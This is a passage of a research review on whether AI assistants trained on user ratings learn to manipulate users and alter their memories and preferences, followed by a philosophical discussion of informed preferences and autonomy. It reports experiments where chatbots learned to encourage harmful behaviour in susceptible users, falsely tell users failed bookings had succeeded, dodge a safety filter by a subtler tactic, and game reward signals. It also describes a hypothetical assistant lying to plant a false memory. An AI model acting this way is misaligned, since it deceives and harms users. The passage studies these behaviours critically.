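Some experiments have tested whether systems learn to influence people in practice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, received ratings and trained on them.

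The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in some situations. In therapy-like conversations, for example, users liked it when the chatbot supported their wish to take drugs or steal. The chatbot showed almost no harmful behaviour at first in most settings, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users. In another setting, a tool for booking tickets returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling.

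Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give it to them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A memory-altering assistant might likewise learn to target susceptible users, since people differ greatly in how readily they accept a false record, as the brand experiment with doctored photographs showed.

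Two safeguards had limited success. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned the subtler tactic of discouraging the trip.

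Williams and colleagues didn't test memory. The booking lie comes closest, since it gives the user a false belief about something that just happened, but the user never has to recall an experience. The experiment also provides little evidence on long-term influence. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They attributed this to the training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

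Simulated users may also behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flattered and agreed with the chatbot more than it did with them, while in human conversations the chatbot was the more sycophantic side. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so in its next reply, whereas in human conversations sycophancy on either side encouraged it on the other. This makes it hard to predict the direction of the error in an experiment with simulated users.

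In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta tested a related form of training on real users, combining a reward for predicted "love" reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A small weight on love raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7 per cent in a live test, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28 per cent. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on love, it repeatedly ended its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a love reaction to close a conversation, so the model may simply have learned to prompt that reaction. The peak-end rule suggests that a warm ending could also improve how users remember a conversation, but the test did not measure what they later remembered.

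A system can earn higher predicted scores without influencing anyone. Nie and colleagues report that the reward model scored one version of Meta's social chatbot higher than its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on prompts from users. In the live test, however, the share of users engaging hardly changed, and the amount they engaged fell by 2.9 per cent. Training had raised the score by exploiting a weakness in the reward model rather than in the users. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, the misleading assistant satisfied real people until they saw the outcome.

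It is also unclear how much of chatbots' flattery comes from training on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly earlier, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. OpenAI's account of its withdrawn ChatGPT update, relayed in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), is compatible with this. The company said its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the new signal from users' ratings weakened that restraint. A chatbot might write flattering recaps because it learned from flattering text, in which case changing the reward would only partly solve the problem.

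None of these training experiments measured whether a system had altered anyone's memory. They support the general claim that training can reinforce whatever earns good ratings, including deception, but they don't show whether a system would learn to alter users' memories.

### Penalising changes in preference or memory

One proposed fix is to penalise a system for changing people. Micah Carroll and others developed a version for recommender systems in 2022. They describe it as learning from users' histories how their preferences change, and evaluating recommendations by the preferences users would have had naturally. They ran their experiments in simulation.

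For memory, this might work through a simple penalty. Suppose the assistant's score is the later rating minus λ points for each point by which the assistant has changed the user's memory. Trip A with the recap then scores 9 − 3λ and trip B still scores 8, so trip B scores higher whenever λ is above one-third.

But the penalty gives the wrong result if the user's memory of the better trip has faded. Suppose the user would remember trip B as a 5 and trip A as a 6 without help, but an accurate reminder would restore trip B to 8.

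| Assistant's plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Trip A, no recap | 6 |
| Trip A, flattering recap | 9 − 3λ |
| Trip B, no reminder | 5 |
| Trip B, accurate reminder | 8 − 3λ |

No value of λ makes trip B the best choice. The accurate reminder changes memory by 3 points, as much as the flattering recap does, so the penalty is the same for both. A better penalty would measure the distance from ratings the user made at the time, which would leave the accurate reminder at 8 and again favour trip B for any λ above one-third. This penalty requires a record of the original ratings and assumes that the original experience is the right standard.

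Estimating natural change is difficult too. Users who get no recaps from the developer may still see ones made by other companies or by the friends they travelled with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the study of changing preferences from one user to a whole population, where the people around a user also affect that user's preferences. If nearly everyone used such assistants, hardly anyone would be left to show how preferences change without them.

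A penalty also needs a measure of what has changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that developers should treat alignment as controlling how AI influences people's preferences over time. It separates short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. A recap might make someone want to return to a particular island without affecting how much they value time with their family. To use a single penalty on preference change, developers would have to decide how much each kind matters.

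### Ignoring the effect on the user

Other researchers have proposed objectives that score a system's effects on the world as though its actions hadn't changed the person. In the trip example, the assistant would get 6 for trip A and 8 for trip B whether or not it made a recap, so it would recommend trip B.

This removes the reward for changing the user's memory but doesn't discourage the change, since the assistant scores the same with or without the recap. If users give a thumbs-up to attractive albums, or if the model has learned to write cheerfully, it will produce flattering recaps anyway and alter memories as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues note that the approach assumes such side effects are fairly harmless. They add that Sebastian Farquhar and others, who proposed one version of the approach, showed in a simulated recommender system that this assumption can fail.

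ParetoUD would handle the trips better in some circumstances, depending on what the user would have done without the assistant. The version of the user who hasn't seen a recap rates trip A a 6 and trip B an 8, so ParetoUD rules out trip A if the user would otherwise have chosen trip B. But if the user would have stayed at home and given the week a 5, both versions of the user prefer either trip to staying at home. They disagree about which trip is better, so ParetoUD allows both.

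A developer could combine these ideas by training the trip recommender and the recap writer separately. The recommender could learn from ratings users give during the trips. The recap writer could learn to match the original photographs, messages and ratings, with no reward for how users respond. The incentive to alter users' memories could return if the developer chose between versions of the recap writer by how many users booked another trip.

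## Studies of people who use AI systems over weeks and months

Formal models can show that a training objective would reward an assistant for changing what its users want, but they can't show whether users' preferences actually change. Three recent experiments tested this by randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI conversation for three or four weeks. Preferences shifted, mostly by modest amounts. None of the experiments measured whether people's memories had changed, so altered memory is only one of several possible causes.

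### Whom people want to confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, began with two short experiments. Participants wrote a few sentences about an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to another participant.

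Most of the gap between the two groups appears to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again. In the chatbot group, 358 of 529 people (68 per cent) had wanted an AI partner before the chat, and that share rose by only about 2 percentage points afterwards. In the group that talked to a stranger, 258 of 415 people (62 per cent) had wanted an AI partner, and the share fell by about 17 points. One likely reason for the fall is that people found the stranger 1.2 points less judgmental, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the wording changed slightly between the two questions.

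The month-long experiment, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, measured a more lasting change. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both a chatbot and a human.

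| Assigned topics | Would choose a chatbot | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group is a useful comparison because its members also talked to ChatGPT every day. The share of people willing to confide in a chatbot rose by about 13 percentage points in the personal group relative to the non-personal group.

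That estimate depends on the groups being alike at the start, and they don't seem to have been. The personal group's initial preference for chatbots was 11 points higher than the non-personal group's. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons. Selective dropout may explain the gap. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but excluded most of them, largely for missing surveys or daily tasks, and people who disliked discussing their feelings with a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences and still found that the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were three times as high in the personal group. The adjustment can't remove other differences between the people who stayed in each group.

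Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how people would have changed over a month without it. It also relied on whom people said they would turn to rather than whom they actually turned to.

### Appeal that fades

A preference measured on the first day can be a poor guide to what people will like a month later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion and claims to have had personal experiences, while others were cold and formal.

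After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on preferences from single interactions. A developer who had collected only first-day ratings here would have overestimated the later advantage almost threefold.

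People's ratings fell, but their wish for more contact did not. After a month, those who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher on intending to seek AI companionship. In a parallel experiment with one conversation, the researchers found no such effect a month later. They also classified 23 per cent of the month-long participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They compare this to research on dependence, in which people keep pursuing something that gives them less and less pleasure.

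One possible explanation is that people remembered the conversations as better than they had found them at the time. Another is that a daily routine is hard to give up, whatever people remember of it. The researchers varied whether the chatbot could see a user's earlier conversations. They call this memory, but it refers to the system's record, not the user's recollection. Access to this record made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. Any effect of AI recaps would therefore probably depend on how the assistant uses its record of the past, not just on whether it has one.

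### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Each week they reported how inclined they were to seek advice on such problems from the chatbot and from close friends or family.

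People still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick response to a pleasant adviser than a gradual change. The initial survey can't settle this, because its questions were about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly questions were about the particular chatbot each person was using.

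People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. Of all the measures in the three experiments, this one comes closest to remembered utility, because people had to look back over several days to give a weekly rating. The lower rating could mean that the interactions got worse, that people judged them by a higher standard, or that people remembered them less fondly.

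Ibrahim and colleagues favour the higher standard as the explanation. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by their chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else could have caused both the smaller gap and the drop.

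They also tested an explanation close to altered memory: a chatbot that always takes the user's side might make them think worse of the other people involved. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more. That is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, though twelve conversations might still have this effect, and blame isn't the same as recollection.

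In the sycophancy study, people felt slightly more understood after three weeks with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, whereas in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, feelings of being understood and connected declined with every version. The topics may explain this difference, since everyone in the sycophancy study discussed personal dilemmas, while many participants in the other study talked about government policy. These results suggest that the appeal of a flattering assistant does not always wear off.

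### How much preferences change anyway

People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to measure this. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

The researchers analysed 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5 per cent of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure is 45.7 per cent with a threshold of two points and 69.6 per cent with a threshold of one. Some of the smaller movements are probably noise, since people often answer the same question differently when asked it again. Participants also chose preferences they thought the event might affect, so the rate for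 preferences in general should be lower.

The events didn't necessarily cause all of these changes. Measuring how much people's ratings changed when their planned event was cancelled would help check this, but Li and colleagues excluded those cases from their main estimate. Also, 87 per cent of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so the sample is not representative of the general population, though it is fairly representative of the people whose judgements developers train on.

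These rates aren't directly comparable to the 13-point shift in the OpenAI experiment, because they count individuals who moved in either direction, and many of those movements cancel out in a group average. They matter more to a developer who sees one user's choices change and has no comparison group. If that user has just had a new experience, the chance of a large change in related preferences is roughly one in six, even if no assistant tried to influence them.

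Assistants are not very good at following ordinary changes in preferences either. The researchers tested AI models on simulated users whose preferences had changed after a life event they mentioned in conversation. On 109 difficult questions where the event was the only clue, GPT-6 Astra picked the new preference 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among the five options, and Gemini 4 Argon picked it 51 per cent of the time. An assistant with an outdated profile could keep reminding a user of what they used to enjoy, which might slow a change in their preferences.

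### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments assign people to use a chatbot in a certain way, so they can't show how often harmful influence occurs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* looked for such influence in conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A conversation counted as having severe potential to distort beliefs if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. This occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in roughly 0.05 per cent.

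The researchers also looked for users who handed their moral judgements over to Claude. Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers found no case in which a user clearly ended up with a judgement at odds with their own values, but they could only have detected one if the user had said so before the conversation ended.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with under 1 per cent in software development. Claude seldom invented facts outright and more often agreed with what the user already suspected, most commonly about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In some conversations it called a user's partner manipulative or abusive, and the user decided to end the relationship on that basis.

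Such a user may come to remember the relationship differently, as old arguments take on a new meaning, and want to leave because of it. Memory would then have changed a preference with far greater consequences than a choice of holiday. The user may also have been right about the partner, or may have been persuaded without remembering any past event differently. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't compare a user's earlier and later accounts of the relationship.

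In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This doesn't establish that individual users were drifting, because different people may have started giving ratings, or the same people may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

### What people say about their own memories

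Two interview studies did ask about memory. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) invited 12 people to use an AI tool to edit photographs from their own lives, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. One woman added sunshine to a picture in which the sky looked overcast, because she remembered the day as unbearably hot. Her edit made the sky less accurate but arguably brought the picture closer to how the day had felt. The researchers use the term "felt memory" for what people were trying to match.

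Eight of the 12 participants worried that editing could change what they remembered. One said, "I feel like my memory has been altered." Another had replaced a friend's hat with her own in a holiday picture, and realised she might forget in a few years that they had swapped hats. When she removed a crowd from a different photograph, the tool also deleted a pier that had helped her remember where she was. A flattering recap could likewise omit the missed ferry as a side effect of tidying up.

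Editing also prompted all 12 participants to notice details or make connections that they hadn't thought of before. But Wu and colleagues saw each person only once, for about 90 minutes. They had no independent record of the events to check the details against, so some may be products of the editing rather than real memories.

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had spent at least a month talking to chatbots that imitate someone who has died. One woman showed an old photograph to the chatbot playing her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf, wrapping it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up.

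This case concerned the woman's own life and someone she loved, whereas the laboratory experiments used robbery videos and animated accidents. Still, she was left in doubt and didn't report a new memory. Other participants felt that their real memories had become stronger, or that the dead person's faults had faded. The participants partly caused these changes themselves by choosing what to tell the chatbot. One left out matters that she thought her family should keep private.

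Neither study can separate the effect of AI from what would have happened without it. Mourners may idealise the dead without a chatbot, and unedited old photographs also bring back memories. Li and Lan's interview guide also included a question about whether the AI had "subtly influenced" people's memories, which could have prompted some of them to say yes. Neither study measured whether a changed memory led anyone to want something different.

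### Other explanations for the shifts

Persuasion can change what people want by giving them reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme political views. Because persuasion doesn't require people to remember their own experience, it should also work on options that are new to them. An effect that appears only among people with a relevant past experience would point more towards memory.

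Habituation explains the fading appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbot better than memory does, because people gave their ratings right after each conversation, when they had little to recall. But habituation doesn't explain why they still wanted more AI companionship.

Learning is harder to separate from altered memory because it also depends on memory. After five minutes with a chatbot, participants in the short experiments by Shi and colleagues rated its emotional support about 1.1 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. Those who had originally wanted a human now rated it about as highly as those who wanted AI had before talking to anyone. They would have to remember the conversation to act on this next time, but their memory of it could be accurate. Their new preference would then be better informed than the old one, and a developer would be right to learn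 from it. To support the worry, a study would therefore have to show that people's memories differ from their experiences, not only that people rely on memory.

People may also draw a mistaken conclusion from an accurate memory. Someone who remembers confiding in ChatGPT every day for a month could infer that they like doing it, even though the researchers assigned the topic. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people sometimes work out their preferences from what they believe they chose.

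Changed circumstances are the easiest cause of changed preferences to rule out in an experiment, because random assignment spreads events such as new jobs and breakups across the groups, at least until people drop out. In ordinary use, a chatbot can help change those circumstances. A person who leaves a partner on its advice will want different things afterwards, even if they remember the relationship accurately.

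### What a memory measure would add

Adding one would be cheap, since most of these researchers had already recorded something that they could later have asked people to recall.

| Study | What the researchers could add | Result that would suggest altered memory |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, short experiments | Ask people to describe and rate the same emotional event again a week later | Accounts change more after a chat with AI than after a chat with a person |
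| Shi and colleagues, month-long experiment | Have people rate each conversation at the time and again at the end | Personal conversations seem better in hindsight than they did at the time |
| Kirk and colleagues | Ask people on the last day how engaging they found the first conversation | People who want more companionship overestimate their original rating |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Have people rate conversations with friends on the same day and again at the end | Same-day ratings match across groups, but later ones are lower in the sycophantic group |
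| Li and colleagues (*HorizonBench*) | Have people rate the event as it happens and recall it in later surveys | Preferences follow the recalled rating more closely than the original one |
| Wu and colleagues | Return a year later and ask which photograph is the original | People pick the edited version and describe the day to match it |
| Li and Lan | Record people's memories before they start using the chatbot | Details that the chatbot invented turn up in later accounts |

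*Who's in Charge?* is missing from the table because a single transcript has no later point at which to ask.

Most of these additions would show only that memory and preference had changed together. To test whether altered memory caused the shift in preference, researchers could show a random half of the participants their own original ratings and notes just before asking what they want next. If altered memory caused part of the shift, this reminder should shrink it. If people had got used to the chatbot or been persuaded by it, the reminder should make less difference, although seeing their old answers might also make people want to appear consistent.

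Such a test would need many participants. If reminders halved the 13-point shift in the OpenAI experiment, the researchers would need about 900 people with reminders and 900 without, all discussing personal topics, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That total is nearly twice the number of people they analysed in the whole experiment.

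## Which memory-driven changes in preference should count

If a study showed that an AI recap had changed what someone remembers and, as a result, what they want, a developer would still have to decide whether the assistant should act on the new preference. On the informed-preference view, the new preference should get less weight, like any preference based on a false belief. On the process view, its weight depends on how the change came about and whether the person would accept it. On the current-self view, what the person wants now has authority, whatever the cause.

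A variation on the asparagus experiments shows where these views disagree. Nina has never liked asparagus. An assistant with instructions to improve her diet tells her that she loved it as a small child. This is false, but Nina believes it and begins to order asparagus. A year later she eats it every week and enjoys it. (The year of enjoyment is hypothetical.)

### Preferences that rest on a false belief

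If someone asks for a glass of wine without knowing it is poisoned, a friend who knows won't pour it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses this kind of case to separate what it is rational for people to do, given their beliefs, from what they have most reason to do. Under what he calls the Deliberative Theory, people have most reason to do whatever would best achieve what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. A fact is relevant if knowing it would change what the person wants.

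By this standard, Nina's first order of asparagus should count for little if she would have ordered something else had she known the story was false.

Kanwal and Tran turn a similar idea into a constraint on AI systems, which they call epistemic integrity. It applies to any belief that influences what a person wants:

expected error in the belief after the interaction ≤ error before it

If the evidence is the user's ratings during the trips, the constraint forbids a flattering recap that raises the remembered rating of trip A from 6 to 9, because the error grows from 0 to 3. It allows an accurate reminder that restores a faded memory of trip B from 5 to 8, because the error falls from 3 to 0.

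Kanwal and Tran limit the constraint to factual errors, so it does not apply to a user who remembers the missed ferry but decides that it no longer matters. Kanwal and Tran also advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce, as it often is for childhood meals.

It is harder to work out what a better-informed person would want. An assistant that acts on its own estimate of Nina's informed preferences could override her while being wrong about both her past and her wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different problem. They regard informed preferences as only a partial solution because people also change through drift, deliberate effort or upheaval, without becoming better or worse informed. Nina's taste for asparagus after a year of eating it looks like such a change.

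### How the change came about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by motives that a person takes as their own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020) quotes a more specific test by the philosopher John Christman, which requires that the person either watched the desire develop and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had been watching.

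Nina wasn't watching, so her case depends on what she would have done. She might have let the assistant go ahead if she had been desperate to eat better, but would have stopped it if she hates being lied to. The test is awkward to apply to false memories, though, because implanting one only works on someone who isn't watching. If Nina had seen the assistant invent the story, she would have had no false belief to accept or resist.

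*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays by Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann compares someone who works at appreciating jazz until they love it with someone who learns to love it from a cult that uses drugs and coercion. Both end up with the same taste, so an objection to the cult can't depend on whether jazz is worth loving. Ammann provisionally judges a change's legitimacy by how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it.

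Nina can stop eating asparagus whenever she likes, but she can't correct for an influence she doesn't know about. Ammann also considers someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system kept suggesting videos about it, and finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A holiday recap seems similar. The user chose to open it and may have read nothing false, but had no say in which photographs it left out.

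One could also ask whether the person endorses the change once they learn its cause. Kanwal and Tran include a similar requirement, reflective endorsement, which judges what happened by the person's preferences at the end of the period. This is weak protection by itself, because the change may have produced the approval, as it did for Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Sincere approval can also be uninformative. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, Parfit (1984) imagines staying home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. He might never have regretted the party either, so his lack of regret can't show that he had the better evening. He suggests comparing how glad he would have been in each case. Nina may be glad that she eats asparagus, but with a different false story she might have been just as glad to eat spinach.

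### What the person wants now

Last year, Nina disliked asparagus and wanted to avoid it. Now that she no longer dislikes it, it would be odd for an assistant to hold her to that wish. Parfit's point that some desires are conditional on their own persistence helps explain why. For example, a person may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still feel like swimming by then. Nina's wish was presumably conditional on disliking asparagus, so it no longer applied once she stopped disliking it.

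Parfit makes a separate argument about values, using Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that it would be irrational for the young man to give his future values the same weight as his present ones, because he now considers those future values worthless. People have to act on the values they currently accept, much as they have to rely on the beliefs they currently hold. For the same reason, they can ignore most desires that they lost by changing their minds.

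Parfit allows an exception when people regard their change of mind as a corruption. This exception is important when an AI system can change people's minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turns out to be easier than continuing to encourage her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified at the start. If her current preference always overrides her earlier one, the assistant can obtain her permission by changing what she wants.

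Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note two problems with giving every version of Alice a vote. Someone would have to decide how much weight her past, present and future selves deserve, and treating her as a series of separate selves ignores what makes her one person.

### Whether enjoyment makes the preference her own

| Stage | Informed-preference view | Process view | Current-self view |
|---|---|---|---|
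| Nina first orders asparagus, believing the story | Discounts it if she would refuse asparagus on learning the truth | Discounts it unless she had agreed to this sort of influence | Counts it |
| A year later she enjoys asparagus and still believes the story | Counts it if she would still want asparagus on learning the truth | Doubtful, since she can't accept or reject a cause she doesn't know about | Counts it |
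| She learns the truth and keeps eating asparagus | Counts it | Counts it from then on | Counts it |

Real enjoyment does a lot to make the preference Nina's own, because at first she had only the false story to base it on, and after a year she also has some fifty meals that she can remember accurately. If learning the truth about her childhood would no longer change what she wants, that truth has stopped being a relevant fact in Parfit's sense. But if she enjoys asparagus mainly because it seems to connect her with happy childhood summers, the preference still depends on the story and may not last if she learns the truth.

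An example from Parfit seems to count against this answer. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug, so that they wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which they can always satisfy. The drug is neither pleasant nor harmful. Adding up satisfied desires would imply that he had done them a favour, which he finds implausible. He prefers to count only what he calls global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer not to become addicted, however easily they could get the drug.

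Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the injection example is coherent. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, the injection must be pleasant if people want it while they are having it. Heathwood therefore sees little difference between the injection and a friend introducing someone to a healthy new food that they come to crave every day. On this account, Nina's weekly asparagus is good for her.

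But a friend would normally say "try this", whereas the assistant lied, and Nina may object to the lie even if she is happy with the result. Parfit explains how theories of well-being disagree about whether such a lie is bad for her. If only experiences matter, a deception she never discovers does her no harm. If it matters whether her desires about her own life are fulfilled, the lie is bad for her as long as she wants not to be deceived, even if she never finds out. She probably still has that desire, unlike her old dislike of asparagus. On what Parfit calls an Objective List Theory, the lie can be bad for her whether or not she minds.

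Heathwood also separates what would benefit people from what they must accept. In one of his examples, a billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, along with a pill that would make them want all three. Heathwood thinks that the new life would be better for this person if it satisfied more of their desires, but that it wouldn't be irrational to turn it down. By the same logic, Nina could reasonably have refused a planted memory that would have done her good.

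A developer can therefore serve the preference without approving of how it arose. The assistant should order asparagus when Nina asks for it, but the developer shouldn't treat her later satisfaction as a reward for the false story in training. That would teach the assistant to invent more false stories.

All three views agree once Nina knows the truth and makes up her own mind, which is a good reason to tell her. Telling her also fits the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that developers should train general-purpose assistants to meet standards for good assistance, not simply to satisfy preferences. They suggest that a good assistant admits that it is uncertain about what a person wants, helps them make an informed choice, and lets their values change without manipulating them.

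In the holiday example, enjoyment is weaker evidence that the changed preference should count. A user who takes another trip like A and again rates it 6 has enjoyed it, but would have rated another trip like B 8. The new experience doesn't show whether the false memory kept the user from a better choice.

### The objection that every memory is altered

People rebuild their memories each time they recall them, so there may be no unaltered memory to compare an altered one with. If so, discounting preferences that rest on altered memories would mean discounting nearly all preferences, and discounting only those that an AI system has influenced would be arbitrary.

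The premise is largely right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because memories can be more or less accurate. The car in the accident video passed either a stop sign or a yield sign, and people who named the wrong one were mistaken, even though it is normal to reconstruct memories. There are often records to check a memory against. A message sent from the queue can show that the user missed the ferry, and ratings made during the trip can show that a remembered 9 is further from the original than a remembered 7. Judging epistemic integrity requires only this sort of comparison, to see whether the assistant made the error larger, so the memory need not have been perfect beforehand.

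Philosophers of autonomy face a similar objection, since upbringing and culture shape even the values people use to judge their other desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* responds that people needn't be the ultimate source of their desires to be autonomous, if they can assess those desires critically. A false memory interferes with this ability by giving people false information on which to base their assessment.

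The objection is harder to answer when no record exists or the record leaves out what matters. Nobody rated Nina's dinners when she was four, for example. Even a good record of a holiday can't determine how much an hour in a queue should matter a year later.

It also applies more strongly to rules that limit how far an assistant may change what people want, because these do need a baseline. Kanwal and Tran propose such a rule, called bounded influence. At each step, it measures how far the person's expected preferences with the assistant are from those expected under a chosen alternative. The alternative doesn't have to be the absence of any assistant. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor for an educational system, and an album made by a friend could serve for a recap.

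The rule limits both the distance at each step and the sum of the distances over time. Suppose each monthly recap raises the user's preference for places like trip A by half a point, and the preference would otherwise have stayed the same. After six months the distances are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, which add up to 10.5. A single recap that raised the preference by 3 points in the first month and kept it there would give a sum of 18.

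Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at each step as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline. With a limit of 1, it would rule out the monthly recaps from the third month on, even though the preference never moves by more than half a point at a time. Any lasting difference will also eventually exceed the limit on the sum, even a taste for vegetables that the person is glad to have.

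### Therapy and healthier eating

Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for problems such as addiction, where a person's existing preferences may be part of the harm. Researchers have discussed planting false memories to help with such problems, including memories that might make people less afraid of the dentist. In *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016) describe sharp disagreement among experts. Sher proposed exploring the use of implanted "good" memories in psychotherapy, under strict ethical and legal control. Childress replied that this would violate people's dignity and autonomy, and that even considering it would be dangerous for a democratic society.

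Drugs such as propranolol can weaken the emotional force of a traumatic memory without erasing it or changing what the person believes happened. This is easier to defend on the informed-preference view because it needn't introduce a factual error, and patients can consent to it. People are still wary of such drugs. In an earlier survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 54 per cent wanted the option of taking one if they became the victim of a violent crime, but only 18 per cent said they would take it.

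Nash and colleagues surveyed adults in the United States and the United Kingdom about planting false memories, using a market research company and quotas for age and sex. They analysed answers from 758 people in their first study. Participants imagined being severely obese and seeing a therapist, whose treatment improved their diet and helped them lose weight. In the scenario, the therapist revealed months later that the treatment had worked by planting false childhood memories, either of loving healthy foods or of being ill after eating unhealthy ones.

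Participants rated the acceptability of the therapy on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 3.93 if it were done to them and 3.78 if it were done to others. They rated it slightly lower for morality (3.48) and ethics (3.47). The most common answer was that the therapy would be completely unacceptable, while a sizeable minority took the opposite extreme, so averages near the middle of the scale don't show that people were undecided.

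Participants rated planting happy memories about half a point more acceptable than planting unpleasant ones. British participants were somewhat more favourable than Americans, and men were more favourable than women. Reading about the costs of obesity did not reliably change the ratings. People who expected false memories to change eating habits were more likely to approve, though the survey can't show whether expectation led to approval or the reverse.

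In a second study, 240 people explained their views in their own words. Some gave more than one reason.

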